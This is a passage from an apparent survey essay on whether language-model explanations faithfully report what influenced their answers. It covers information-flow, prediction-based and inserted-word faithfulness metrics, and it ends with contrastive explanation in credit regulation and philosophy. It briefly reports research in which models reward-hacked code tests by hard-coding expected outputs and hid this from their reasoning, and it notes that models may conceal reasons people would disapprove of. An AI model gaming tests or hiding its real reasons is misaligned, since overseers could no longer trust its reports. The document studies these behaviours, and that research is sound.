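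Whether the omission matters depends on what the reader wants to know. A reader who only wants to know whether the answer is correct can check the argument, wherever it came from. But the omission misleads a reader who wants to know how well the model will do without the guess. In Martin's case, it is harder to tell whether the argument is valid because sensible people could weigh the same facts differently, so the manager has more reason to care why the model weighed them as it did.

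### Completeness as information flow

Another way to define completeness doesn't depend on naming anything. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, ask whether the information that determines the answer passes through the chain of thought or goes around it. Let P be the prompt, C the chain and A the answer. They set three conditions:

- Sufficiency: the chain leaves little uncertainty about the answer, so the entropy H(A | C) is low.
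- Completeness: once we know the chain, the prompt tells us almost nothing more about the answer. In symbols, I(P; A | C) ≈ 0, where I is the mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another.
- Necessity: changing the chain changes the answer.

Completeness in this sense rules out the direct effect from the mediation example but allows the indirect one, so a chain can be complete without naming the influence. Suppose the model's chain about Martin always contains one of two remarks, "He meant to mislead the board" or "He was short of time". Whatever his name is, the model answers "yes" in 95% of runs after the first remark and 35% after the second. With his original name, it makes the first remark in 75% of runs, so it answers "yes" in 0.75 × 95% + 0.25 × 35% = 80% of runs overall. With the other name, it makes the first remark in 80% of runs and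 answers "yes" in 83% overall.

These are the same three points as before. Anyone who knows which remark the model made can predict the verdict equally well whether or not they know the name, so the chain is complete. But it includes no statement that the name had any effect, and the manager who reads "He meant to mislead the board" can't tell whether the model would have made that remark under the other name.

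Completeness does help her somewhat. If nothing outside the text affects the verdict, she can reject the remark when the evidence doesn't support it. This helps less when the remark is plausible, as nudged reasoning usually is. To find the bias, she would have to compare many reasoning chains written under both names.

The definition also admits some useless explanations. Jia and colleagues note that completeness can hold trivially when the answers carry no information, such as when a model always says "yes". A chain that consists only of "The answer is yes" explains nothing, yet it meets all three conditions if the model copies its final answer from the chain.

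In practice, pushing information through the written reasoning seems to make models mention hints more often. Jia and colleagues trained models by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, and compared ordinary training with several variants. In the most consistent variant, only the chain-of-thought positions contributed directly to changes in the network's weights. One task was to repair faulty code, and models could cheat by listing the expected outputs of the visible tests. Models cheated after both kinds of training, but they almost never revealed this in their reasoning after ordinary training and often did after the modified training. The modified training also kept models more open about wrong hints in maths problems, although they had seen no hints during training.

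Measuring information flow is less reliable. Jia and colleagues compared their metrics with the hint test on two models, one of which disclosed hints in 89.4% of flips and the other in 54.3%. Several metrics ranked them in the same order as the hint test, but one necessity metric reversed it. With only two models, a metric that ranked them at random would get the order right half the time.

### Prediction as the measure of enough detail

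Zaman and Srivastava suggest, as a practical standard, that an explanation should include enough for an outside observer to work out what the model would answer. They add that a chain could meet this standard and still leave out a hint. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turn the idea into a measure by testing whether an explanation helps someone predict the model's answers to related questions.

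They give a second model, the predictor, a question and the first model's answer, such as whether a patient has heart disease. The predictor then has to guess what the first model will say about a similar patient, once without seeing the first model's explanation and once with it. The normalized simulatability gain, or NSG, is

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

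If the explanation raises the predictor's accuracy from 70% to 80%, it removes a third of the errors, so the NSG is 33%. An explanation that makes predictions worse has a negative NSG.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of questions about health, business and ethics. The second question in each pair was a real case from the same dataset that differed from the first in at most two features. Averaged over five predictors, the NSG ranged from 11% to 37%, so every model's explanations helped the predictors. Some of the remaining errors were unavoidable because models don't always give the same answer to the same question. For Qwen3-32B, the measured NSG was 36%, while a perfect predictor would have reached 78%.

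Most of this gain remains when a different model writes the explanation, so much of it doesn't depend on a model's knowledge of itself. When Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one by a different model that had given the same answer, the average NSG for each model family was 28–33%, compared with 30–36% for the model's own explanations. The models' own explanations scored slightly higher in all five families, which Mayne and colleagues see as evidence that models have some access to their own reasoning.

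Some explanations were also much worse than the average. Between 5% and 15% were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the next answer wrong. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to either drive on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to drive on, explaining that it preferred not to intervene when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve and kill the men. Such dilemmas had the lowest average NSG, at 6%, while questions about diabetes had the highest, at 43%. Mayne and colleagues warn that an average may not give enough assurance where safety depends on the worst case.

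Prediction has clear advantages over the hidden-hint test as a rule for what an explanation should mention. It doesn't require the model to mention a planted hint for its own sake, and it can reward a sentence that covers many small influences at once, such as "Thirty minor details counted against Martin". It also penalises an explanation that names the right factor but misstates its effect. How much detail is enough still depends on which related questions the predictor has to answer, and Mayne and colleagues leave that choice to whoever designs the test. If none of the questions changes the professor's opinion, an explanation isn't penalised for omitting it.

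Even a well-chosen set of questions can miss a small influence. Suppose the predictor has to guess the verdict on Martin under each of his two names. The model answers "yes" in 80% of runs with one name and 83% with the other, so the best guess is "yes" both times. Disclosing the name's effect would change neither guess, so it would not raise the explanation's NSG. The test could credit the disclosure only if the predictor had to estimate the probability of "yes" instead of guessing the verdict.

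## The inserted-word test: mention influences in proportion to their effect

A test can detect a small influence if it measures how much the model's answer probabilities change, even when the answer stays the same. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024) modified an existing test to do this in *The Probabilities Also Matter*. The original test, like the hidden-hint test, checked only whether the answer changed, but the tester usually inserted an ordinary word instead of a hint.

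### A man in a blue suit

The original test comes from *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues, 2023). One of its tasks is natural language inference, in which a model reads a description and decides whether a second sentence must be true (entailment), must be false (contradiction) or could be either (neutral). One example describes a man in a black suit playing in an orchestra, and the second sentence is "A tall person in a suit". The model answered "neutral" and explained that not all men are tall. When the researchers inserted "blue" before "suit", the answer changed to "contradiction", which is reasonable because the man's suit is black. But the new explanation was "A man is not a tall person". It leaves out the word that changed the answer, so it counts as unfaithful under the test.

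The researchers looked for such words by inserting random adjectives before nouns and random adverbs before verbs, and by training a second model to suggest insertions that would change the answer. They tested versions of T5-base, an early language model, which they had trained to answer questions from three datasets and explain its answers. Using both methods, they found an insertion that changed the answer but wasn't mentioned in the explanation for 31% to 59% of the questions, depending on the dataset and the version of the model.

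These percentages partly depend on how many insertions the researchers tried. For each method, they tried four insertions in each of four places, and counted a question as a failure if any one of them failed. Suppose each insertion has a 3% chance of changing the answer without appearing in the explanation. Sixteen independent tries would then produce at least one failure for 39% of questions, and a hundred would do so for 95%. Atanasova and colleagues note that more tries could produce a higher figure. With enough tries, almost any explanation will fail, because there are so many possible influences and the tester needs to find only one that the explanation omits.

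They also concede that an explanation can leave out the inserted word and still accurately report other factors behind the answer, much as Zaman and Srivastava later argued in defence of chains of thought. They add that an inserted word may work indirectly, by making the model rely on a different part of the sentence. Even then, they presume that the explanation should mention the word, because inserting it changed the answer.

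Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, object to the whole family of tests. They argue that many of these tests measure only whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another, because the tests don't examine the network's internals. Siegel and colleagues reply that if inserting a word changes the output, the model's real reasoning depends on that word in that context. This seems right, but it establishes only that the word mattered. An explanation that names the word could still be wrong about how it mattered.

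### The explanation that copies everything

Siegel and colleagues identify two faults in the original test. First, it treats every influence as all or nothing. With two possible answers, a word that raises the probability of one from 49% to 51% changes the answer, so it counts. A word that raises it from 1% to 49% doesn't count, although its effect is 24 times as large. The twenty-first detail about Martin caused the same problem for the hidden-hint test.

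The other fault is that the test penalises omissions but never penalises mentions. A model that repeated the whole prompt as its explanation would always include the inserted word, so it would get a perfect score while telling the reader nothing. Despite this, the one-sided version remained in use. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) used string matching to score explanations by whether they contained the inserted word.

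This second fault is also a reason not to require models to state every influence. A model that only copies its prompt hasn't said that the prompt influenced it, but it could add, "Every word above affected my answer." For a standard language model that is probably true, if tiny effects count. It is probably true of every other prompt too, so Martin's manager would learn nothing about this verdict from it. She learns something from a mention only if the model would have left the factor out had it not mattered. She can therefore learn less from each mention as an explanation comes closer to mentioning everything.

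The argument doesn't apply if the explanation also gives the size of each effect. The earlier sentence that gave Martin's three features −50, +20 and +3 points covered everything on its list and was still informative, because different effects would have produced different numbers. The copying strategy discredits only a requirement to mention influences without giving their sizes, and most tests of explanations check only for mentions.

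### Joyous horses

To measure the size of an effect, Siegel and colleagues use the total variation distance, or TVD, between the model's probabilities before and after the insertion. If P(x) and Q(x) are the two probabilities of answer x, then

TVD = ½ × Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|,

where the sum runs over all the possible answers. It is 0 if nothing changes and 1 if the model moves from certainty about one answer to certainty about another. The factor of ½ is there because probability that leaves one answer arrives at another, so the sum counts it twice.

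In one example, the description is "Three people are riding a carriage pulled by four horses" and the second sentence is "The horses are scrawny". Llama 2 70B gave "neutral" a probability of 75.0% and "contradiction" 23.6%. After the researchers inserted "joyous" before "horses", "neutral" fell to 4.9% and "contradiction" rose to 94.4%, while "entailment" stayed at 0.1%. The total variation distance (TVD) is therefore ½ × (70.1 + 70.8 + 0) = 70.45 percentage points, or about 0.70. The new explanation was "The horses are joyous, so they are not scrawny", which mentions the inserted word.

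Their new score, the correlational counterfactual test (CCT), is the correlation between the TVD and whether the explanation mentions the word. It ranges from −1 to 1, and is positive if explanations tend to mention the words with larger effects. For mentions that are simply present or absent, it equals

(mean TVD of mentioned words − mean TVD of unmentioned words) / (standard deviation of all TVDs) × √(share mentioned × share unmentioned).

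The following table lists nine insertions that they published as examples, all for Llama 2 70B.

| Inserted word | TVD | Answer changed? | Mentioned? |
|---|---|---|---|
| takeout (person) | 0.92 | Yes | Yes |
| joyous (horses) | 0.70 | Yes | Yes |
| gloriously (playing) | 0.21 | No | Yes |
| corrupt (father and son) | 0.07 | No | No |
| prominent (doctor) | 0.02 | No | No |
| shaky (man) | 0.02 | No | No |
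| badly (eats) | 0.02 | No | Yes |
| deliriously (resting) | 0.01 | No | No |
| wholesome (boy) | 0.00 | No | No |

The original test would use only "takeout" and "joyous", and both explanations would pass. The CCT uses all nine. The mentioned words have an average TVD of 0.46 and the others 0.02, which gives a correlation of 0.67. The correlation would have been 0.85 if the model had left out "badly", which hardly mattered, and only 0.20 if it had mentioned "badly" but left out "takeout".

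Siegel and colleagues ran the test on three sizes of Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, so the results are mainly of historical interest. They used three tasks: the inference task, multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, and picking which of two sentences violates common sense. When the 70B model answered first and explained afterwards, its explanations omitted 24% of the words that changed its answers to the multiple-choice questions, compared with 29% on the inference task and 70% on the common-sense task. The multiple-choice explanations therefore looked the most faithful on the original test, but they had the lowest CCT, at 0.08, compared with 0.41 for inference and 0.17 for common sense. They were long and repeated much of the question, so they mentioned most inserted words whether or not the words mattered. Their length may reflect the human-written examples they imitated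 from the prompt more than the model.

### Scores that a model can't get by chance

Siegel, Heess and colleagues turned the objection about copying into a definition in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025). A score is α-gameable if some model can reach α even when the words its explanations mention are statistically independent of the words' effects. Knowing whether such a model's explanation mentions a word doesn't help predict whether the word affected the answer.

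They prove that the original test is 1-gameable, 1 being the best possible score. The proof imagines a model that picks its answers at random and copies the prompt as its explanation. It mentions every word that changes an answer, because it mentions every word. The correlational test, by contrast, is no more than 0-gameable. Independent quantities have a covariance of zero, so with enough insertions the expected correlation approaches zero too. (If a model mentions literally everything, its mentions don't vary and the formula gives 0/0, so someone has to set the score to zero by convention.)

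The definition rules out strategies that use no information about which words matter, but not those that use the wrong kind. A model could mention the words people would expect to matter, and do well whenever it happens to respond to the same words as people. Siegel and colleagues also warn that a model trained on such a score might learn to mention only adjectives and adverbs, because the test inserts only those.

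Their simpler version of the test, the phi-CCT, returns to answer flips. It is the phi coefficient, the correlation between two yes-or-no quantities, here whether the word changed the answer and whether the explanation mentions it. This helps with models whose developers don't reveal the probabilities. Suppose a tester inserts 100 words, of which 10 change the answer. The explanations mention 8 of those 10, and 9 of the other 90. They therefore correctly omit 81 words and wrongly omit 2, so

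phi = (8 × 81 − 9 × 2) / √(17 × 83 × 10 × 90) ≈ 0.56.

The four numbers under the root are the counts of words that the explanations mention, words that they omit, words that affect the answer and words that don't.

Counting flips again brings back the problem with 49% and 51%, but this makes little difference to the overall results. Across the experiments, the phi-CCT accounted for 92% of the variation in the CCT, while the original test accounted for only 9%. Few insertions had effects of intermediate size, so counting flips lost little information. The original test's failure to penalise needless mentions seems to have been a far more serious fault than its reliance on flips.

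### Terse and wordy explanations

A model that mentions more of the inserted words will usually include more of both the important and the unimportant ones. The next table compares four invented ways of explaining the same 100 answers. Its last column gives the phi coefficient if half the insertions matter instead of a tenth, while the percentage of important words mentioned and the percentage of unimportant words mentioned both stay the same.

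| Explanations | Mention, of the 10 that matter | Mention, of the 90 that don't | Phi | Phi if half matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terse | 5 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| Medium | 8 | 9 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Wordy | 10 | 30 | 0.41 | 0.71 |
| Copy everything | 10 | 90 | 0 | 0 |

When important words are rare, the terse explanations score best although they omit half of those words. The wordy explanations mention all ten important words, but three-quarters of the words they mention didn't matter. When half the words matter, the order is reversed, even though the explanations are no better or worse and only the tester's choice of insertions has changed.

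In practice, most inserted words are unimportant. On the common-sense task, only 1.4% of insertions changed the answer of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B. This model scored as more faithful on both correlational measures when it was told to be concise, which Siegel and colleagues attribute to the rarity of important words. A developer could therefore raise a model's score just by asking it for shorter explanations.

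To avoid this, they propose a score called F-AUROC. They ask the same model for explanations under five conditions, four with length instructions ranging from "very concise" to "very comprehensive" and one with no length instruction. For each condition, they plot the share of important words that the explanations mention against the share of unimportant words mentioned. They join the outermost points and measure the area under the line. A model scores 0.5 if its mentions carry no information about which words are important, and a perfect model scores 1. If the terse, medium and wordy rows of the table came from one model, its score would be about 0.94, regardless of how many insertions mattered.

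A single correlation mixes together how well a model's explanations distinguish important words from unimportant ones and how many words they mention. F-AUROC separates the two, which makes it useful for comparing models. But it doesn't help choose which explanation to show Martin's manager, since the terse and wordy versions contribute to the same score. If she would rather read twenty harmless details than miss one sign of bias, she should ask for the wordy version, while someone with thousands of verdicts to review might reasonably prefer the terse one.

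### Larger models do better

Siegel and colleagues tested 75 models from 13 families on three tasks similar to those in the earlier study, with 20,000 insertions per task. Within each family, larger models had higher F-AUROC scores. All the faithfulness scores in the study also rose with the models' accuracy on the tasks. Training a model to follow instructions let users make its explanations longer or shorter, but it didn't clearly improve the trade-off between mentioning important words and leaving out unimportant ones. The newest commercial models in the study were small ones such as GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, so it's unclear whether the trend extends to current models.

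One reading is that larger models have better access to their own reasoning. Another is that they have become better at solving these tasks the way people do and at writing the explanations people would write. A model that has learned both will accurately explain its answer to an everyday question with one natural solution, even without any knowledge of itself. Siegel and colleagues raise this possibility and suggest testing it with ambiguous questions with several plausible routes to an answer. This second reading also fits Mayne and colleagues' finding that one model's explanations help predict another model's answers nearly as well as that model's own explanations do.

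The distinction matters for Martin because nobody thinks his name is a good reason for a verdict. An explanation that imitates human reasons would leave it out, no matter how large the model is. Siegel and colleagues warn that if models are more likely to hide reasons that people would disapprove of, tests on ordinary questions could systematically overestimate how faithful the models' explanations are.

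Because the method inserts single words, it also misses redundant reasons, such as the two incriminating facts about Martin. It counts any appearance of the word as a mention, so an explanation that said "the word 'blue' is irrelevant here" would get credit even if the word had affected the answer. The researchers tried using language models to judge mentions more intelligently, but early results suggested that this would introduce other errors.

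### Training models to disclose what mattered

If a score is hard to game, it might also work as a reward. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) tried this with two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*. Their example resembles Martin's case. Jordan stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report, and the model has to say whether the motive was to be helpful or to take credit. If the model answers "to be helpful", the researchers say that the factors behind this answer are unknown, "and that is fine". They then insert "secretly" before "stayed", and the answer changes to "to take credit". Because that word changed the answer, the explanation should mention it, whatever else influenced the model.

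The researchers therefore rewarded an explanation if it mentioned the inserted text when that text had changed the answer, or omitted it when the answer had stayed the same. They didn't require the explanation to be complete. They balanced the data so that half the insertions changed the answer, which meant that a model that always or never mentioned the insertion would earn the reward only half the time. They trained the model with reinforcement learning. It wrote 16 explanations for each prompt, and training made explanations like the higher-rewarded ones more likely. The model wrote each explanation after answering, so these were not chains of thought.

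Some models trained on inserted random words and others on inserted opinions, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A". The table gives the phi-CCT before and after training, for tests that used the same kind of insertion as the training.

| Model and insertion | Familiar tasks, before | Familiar tasks, after | New tasks, before | New tasks, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, random words | 0.05 | 0.54 | −0.07 | 0.07 |
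| Qwen, random words | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Llama, opinions | 0.04 | 0.66 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| Qwen, opinions | 0.06 | 0.61 | 0.05 | 0.69 |

The improvement was large on familiar tasks. On new tasks, Qwen kept all of the improvement for opinions and Llama kept some. Almost none of it carried over for random words, although Cheah and colleagues describe the transfer between datasets as consistent. Random words are probably closer to the problem of finding unexpected influences, because they could be anything, whereas opinions come in a few set phrases that a model can learn to report.

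Transfer between kinds of insertion was weaker still. The results table lists Llama's score on opinions after training on random words as 0.057, hardly different from the untrained model's. The text gives this score as 0.178 and treats it as a hint that Llama had learned a general rule of disclosure, but the table lists 0.178 for the opposite direction, from opinions to random words.

In a separate experiment, the researchers trained models to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. The models became much better at this on data like the training data, but they still struggled to mention those influences in their explanations. So a model that can detect an influence may still not disclose it. Similarly, in the line-width experiment, a model could give a number when asked but didn't mention it unprompted.

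The researchers acknowledge that part of the improvement may come from the model's answers drifting towards old labels. They decided which insertions mattered by running the original model, and didn't update these labels as training changed its behaviour. The reward also depends only on whether the inserted text appears in the explanation. In one example, the question is what Remy, who is in a hurry to give directions, will want to do next. Inserting the word "tutorially" into one option made Llama choose a different one, which said that Remy needed to make sure the directions were accurate. The trained model's explanation was that Remy would go on "without worrying about making sure they are accurate or organized in a tutorially fashion". This contradicts its answer and doesn't say that "tutorially" had any effect, but it received the full reward.

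The trained models also wrote shorter explanations, especially when they didn't mention the insertion. The researchers found no sign that the models were copying long stretches of the prompt, so the balanced reward seems to have prevented that trick. But they note that shorter explanations may omit context that a human overseer needs. Penalising one kind of needless mention may also discourage useful ones.

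### The cut-off hidden in a correlation

Even a correlation, which measures only whether larger influences get more mentions, involves a minimum effect size, because an explanation either mentions a word or doesn't. Siegel and colleagues observe that with such yes-or-no mentions, the CCT is highest when explanations mention exactly the words whose TVD exceeds some threshold, and that this threshold depends on the other effects in the test.

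The best threshold lies halfway between the average effect of the words above it and the average effect of the words below it. For the nine words in the earlier table, the best strategy is to mention only "takeout" and "joyous", whose average TVD is 0.81. The other seven average 0.05, so the threshold is 0.43.

The same calculation for Martin uses the invented effects from the beginning: 60 points for the thank-you slide, 10 for "passed off", 4 for the order of the options, 3 for his name and 0.01 for the comma.

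| Changes included in the test | Best ones to mention | Implied cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Slide, "passed off", order, name, comma | Slide | 32 points |
| "Passed off", order, name, comma | "Passed off" | 6 points |
| Order, name, comma | Order and name | 2 points |

Martin's name has a three-point effect in all three tests, but mentioning it lowers the score in the first two and raises it in the third. The rule therefore has a cut-off, which the tester sets, perhaps without realising, by choosing what else to insert. A fixed minimum of five points is just as arbitrary, but everyone can see it. With the phi-CCT, the cut-off is whether the answer flips, as in the hidden-hint test.

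To mention influences literally in proportion to their effect, an explanation would have to give the size of each effect. Siegel and colleagues define their general score so that a mention can have any degree of importance, and they suggest using such graded mentions in future work. An explanation could then cover every factor on a list and still be informative. Correlation would still be a poor way to check the sizes, because it ignores scale. A model that reported every effect at a tenth of its true size would get a perfect score, even though it told the manager that the thank-you slide moved the verdict by six points instead of sixty.

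Averaging also lets a model score well while leaving out a large influence. Suppose that 10 of 100 insertions change the answer, and the explanations mention nine of those 10 and none of the other 90. The phi coefficient is 0.94. With 1,000 insertions, of which 100 change the answer, a single omission leaves it above 0.99. The score would be the same whether the omitted factor was a harmless adverb or the ethnicity of the person the model is judging. The CCT penalises omitting a large effect more than omitting a small one, but in a large test a single omission would barely change it either.

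In one such omission, Qwen 2.5 72B read about an older man sweeping the ground while someone else entered a building, and had to decide whether the man was outdoors. It gave "neutral" a probability of 99.8%. When Siegel and colleagues described the building as "greyish", the model gave "entailment" a probability of 93.8% and explained only that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors. A reader of that explanation couldn't guess that the building's colour had affected the answer, even if they knew that the model scored well on average.

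So a correlation doesn't justify the omission in an individual case. It describes how a model tends to explain itself across many questions, which helps a developer choose between models, but the manager needs to know what affected one verdict. For influences that nobody would accept as reasons, a tester could calculate a separate score or report the largest effect that the explanations left out. Either would reveal that a model mentions the effect of adverbs but omits the effect of names, if the test included names.

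## Reasons for refusing credit: explanations that compare two outcomes

Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires an American lender that turns down a loan application to explain that particular decision, however well it explains its decisions on average. BankersOnline's *Reg B adverse action*, a discussion on a site for bank staff, quotes the rule, which requires the lender's statement to be specific and give the principal reason or reasons. The lender can't just cite internal policies or say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

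The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, sets no number of reasons but notes that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. The reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender can't leave out any principal reason. If the scoring system counted the age of the applicant's car, the letter may have to list "age of automobile", even if she can't see how that relates to repaying a loan.

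Under the commentary, the lender doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, or how much each factor mattered. It can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the residence was too short.

### Two lawful rankings of the same refusal

Many lenders use a scorecard, which gives an applicant points for each factor and adds them up. The commentary describes two ways to find the principal reasons for a low total. Both select the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below an average, which can be the average for applicants whose totals were at or slightly above the passing score or the average for all applicants. A lender may use either method, or any other that gives substantially similar results to one of them.

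In the following invented example the passing score is 80.

| Factor | Applicant | Marginal approvals | Gap | All applicants | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 30 | 35 | 5 | 52 | 22 |
| Length of credit history | 10 | 22 | 12 | 25 | 15 |
| Credit use | 20 | 24 | 4 | 30 | 10 |
| Total | 60 | 81 | 21 | 107 | 47 |

The main reason for the refusal is her short credit history when she is compared with marginal approvals, but it is her income when she is compared with all applicants, although the application, scorecard and decision are the same. The average serves as the baseline does in an attribution score. Both sets of gaps from the average are complete because they add up to the difference between the totals.

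A lender that used three factors could list them all, and the choice of average would change only their order. If it used thirty factors and had room for four reasons, that choice could determine which reasons the applicant hears about.

A principal reason also need not be one that would have changed the decision by itself. If she had scored the 22 points typical of marginal approvals for her history, her total would have been 72, and the lender would still have refused her. If she had scored the average of 52 for her income, she would have passed with 82. Neither method measures how easily she could change a factor. Scoring 52 for income might take a very large raise, whereas her history will get longer if she waits.

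Both methods assume that each factor has its own points. A neural network has no separate score for income, so a lender that uses such a network would first need attribution scores, which depend on the attribution method as well as the baseline.

### The Austrian phone contract

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered a similar refusal in 2025. An Austrian mobile phone operator had denied a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her creditworthiness insufficient. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a blog post on the case, her credit score was actually good.

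The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, entitles people in CK's position to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The agency told her only that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and claimed that the rest was a trade secret. An Austrian court found this insufficient, according to the CJEU's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). When CK tried to enforce that ruling, a second court appointed an expert to work out what the agency had to tell her. The expert wanted the agency to disclose the data it had used, the mathematical formula, the value it had given her on each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted it to list the scores it had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check her own.

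The Court required an explanation that CK could understand. According to the CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the agency must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a way that shows her which of her data it used and how. Neither an algorithm alone nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough. Covington's *CJEU Clarifies GDPR Rights on Automated Decision-Making and Trade Secrets* (2025), a law firm's summary, quotes the Court's rejection of the "mere communication of a complex mathematical formula". A complete and correct log of all the computations would therefore be a bad explanation for the purposes of this legal right.

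If the agency claims that information is a trade secret, it has to give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much CK may see.

The Court also suggested telling people to what extent a change in their data would have led to a different result. This suits the right's purpose, which concerns an individual outcome. datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* quotes a passage about how a company used someone's data to obtain "a specific result, such as a credit profile". But the suggestion doesn't specify which changes to describe. The loan applicant was 20 points short, and she could have made that up with more income, a longer history or many combinations of the two.

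### Fact and foil

A statement about what would have led to approval is a contrastive explanation. It explains why one outcome (the fact, here refusal) occurred rather than another (the foil, here approval).

In *The Pragmatics of Explanation*, the philosopher Bas van Fraassen (1980) argued that why-questions compare two outcomes even when only one is mentioned. "Why did Adam eat the apple?" can mean "Why the apple rather than some other fruit?" or "Why did he eat it rather than give it back to Eve?" Adam's hunger answers the second question but not the first.

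On his account, a why-question has three parts. The topic, P, is the fact to be explained. The contrast class, X, is a set of alternatives that includes the topic. The relevance relation, R, determines what sort of thing counts as a reason. Someone who asks why blood circulates may want to know the mechanism (the heart pumps it) or the function (it carries oxygen to the tissues). "Because A" is a direct answer if P is true, the other alternatives in X are false, A is true, and A stands in the relation R to P and X.

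Van Fraassen uses this account to explain why we leave out most causes. Slight differences in the Irish elk's speed, height, food supply or hoof area could have determined whether the species survived. Yet biologists explain its extinction by its huge antlers, which sexual selection had favoured although they were a burden in its environment. Van Fraassen accepts that the other factors contributed, but says they were not the salient ones, and that salience depends on the interests and background of the person asking.

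Van Fraassen rejects the idea that an omniscient being would have the complete explanation of an event, while we have only parts of it. This bears directly on the demand to state every influence. An omniscient being with no particular interests would never ask a why-question, so it would have all the information but no explanation. One with interests would ask particular questions, as we do, and would differ from us only in always having the information to answer them.

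Van Fraassen says less about how much a reason has to matter. A good answer should favour the topic over the alternatives, but it can do this without making the topic more probable. In one of his examples, ten of a thousand possible outcomes start with a probability of 9.9% each. The answer lowers one of them to 9% and puts every other outcome at about 0.1%, so that one now stands out. He deliberately gives no formula for how strongly an answer favours the topic, so his account has no cut-off for small influences.

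Lloyd and Anderson (1993), in *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation*, discuss Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon's well-known objection that this theory lets R be any relation at all. Suppose someone asks why John F. Kennedy died on 22 November 1963 rather than on another day that year, and R is astrological influence. A true description of the planets' positions would then be a relevant answer. Kitcher and Salmon conclude that the theory allows almost anything to explain almost anything.

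Lloyd and Anderson reply that, for van Fraassen, accepted science determines which factors are relevant, and context then selects among them. Since science doesn't accept astrology, he can reject the question about Kennedy just as his critics do. Lloyd and Anderson admit that someone with no scientific grounds for excluding astrology shouldn't reject the question. Their reply shows that the theory doesn't let a questioner choose R at will, but it won't satisfy a critic who thinks that relevance doesn't depend on what anyone believes.

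For an automated decision, the first stage can rely on the system itself. Under Regulation B, a lender can't give an applicant's star sign as a reason for refusing credit unless it scored her star sign. With a language model, a tester can change a factor and see whether the answer probabilities move. This rules out factors with no influence, but as we saw, almost every comma in the prompt has some. The first stage therefore leaves many more factors for the second stage than it would with a scorecard that has only a few.

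### The difference condition

Van Fraassen gives the example of a mayor with paresis, a disease that can follow untreated syphilis. The mayor's untreated syphilis explains why he has paresis and his brothers don't. But if every member of his country club has also had untreated syphilis, it doesn't explain why he has paresis and the other members don't.

Peter Lipton made this idea a rule, the difference condition, in *Contrastive Explanation* (1990). To explain why P happened rather than Q, we must cite a cause of P and the absence of a corresponding event in the history of not-Q. In the mayor's case, the cause is his syphilis, and his brother's history contains no corresponding infection. The explanation leaves out causes that both histories share, however important they were.

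Regulation B works in a similar way when a lender scores an application and then has a person review it. If the applicant passes the scoring stage but the reviewer refuses her, the commentary says the reasons must come from the review, even if the scorecard considered the same factors. Successful applicants also passed the scoring stage, so it doesn't distinguish her from them. If her score falls in a band that neither passes nor fails, and the reviewer then refuses her, the reasons must come from both stages.

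Tim Miller defined the idea mathematically for AI in *Contrastive explanation* (2021). He used structural causal models, which represent a system as variables and equations that determine their values. In his definition, a contrastive cause is a pair of settings of the same variables. The actual setting must be part of a cause of the fact, and the other must be part of a cause of the foil in a hypothetical situation where the foil occurs. The two settings must differ, as Lipton's condition requires.

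The loan applicant's history meets this definition, although a change in her history alone could not have changed the decision. Her 10 points for history are part of the cause of the refusal. A hypothetical application with 22 points for history, 38 for income and 20 for credit use would total 80 and be approved, and the 22 points would be part of the cause of the approval. Miller also covers questions about two real cases, such as why a lender refused one person but approved her neighbour.

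Comparing two real cases can remove many influences from an explanation and still leave several of equal weight. In an earlier version of Martin's case, thirty minor details counted against him, each adding 0.1 to the log-odds of "yes", and the model always gave the more probable answer. Suppose the model is also asked about a colleague, Tom, whose description contains only twenty of those details but is otherwise identical. The log-odds are 0.95 for Martin and −0.05 for Tom, so the model answers "yes" for Martin and "no" for Tom. The difference condition removes the twenty details they share, which leaves ten differences of the same size. Lipton's and Miller's conditions don't rank any of these ten above the others.

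We therefore still need a rule about size, but it can't apply only to single differences. A minimum of 0.2 would remove all ten details, although together they account for the whole difference between the two verdicts. Credit refusals can have the same problem. If an applicant scores one point below the marginal average on each of twenty factors, four reasons cover only 4 of the missing 20 points, and any other four would cover just as many. "Slightly below average on twenty factors" would be more accurate, but it probably isn't specific enough for Regulation B.

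### Supplying the missing fact

Language models also give contrastive explanations, such as saying they rejected an option because it lacked something. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tested such claims by supplying what was missing. The questions came with several candidate answers, each with a short profile. The model chose one, then named another candidate it had ruled out and said what that candidate's profile lacked.

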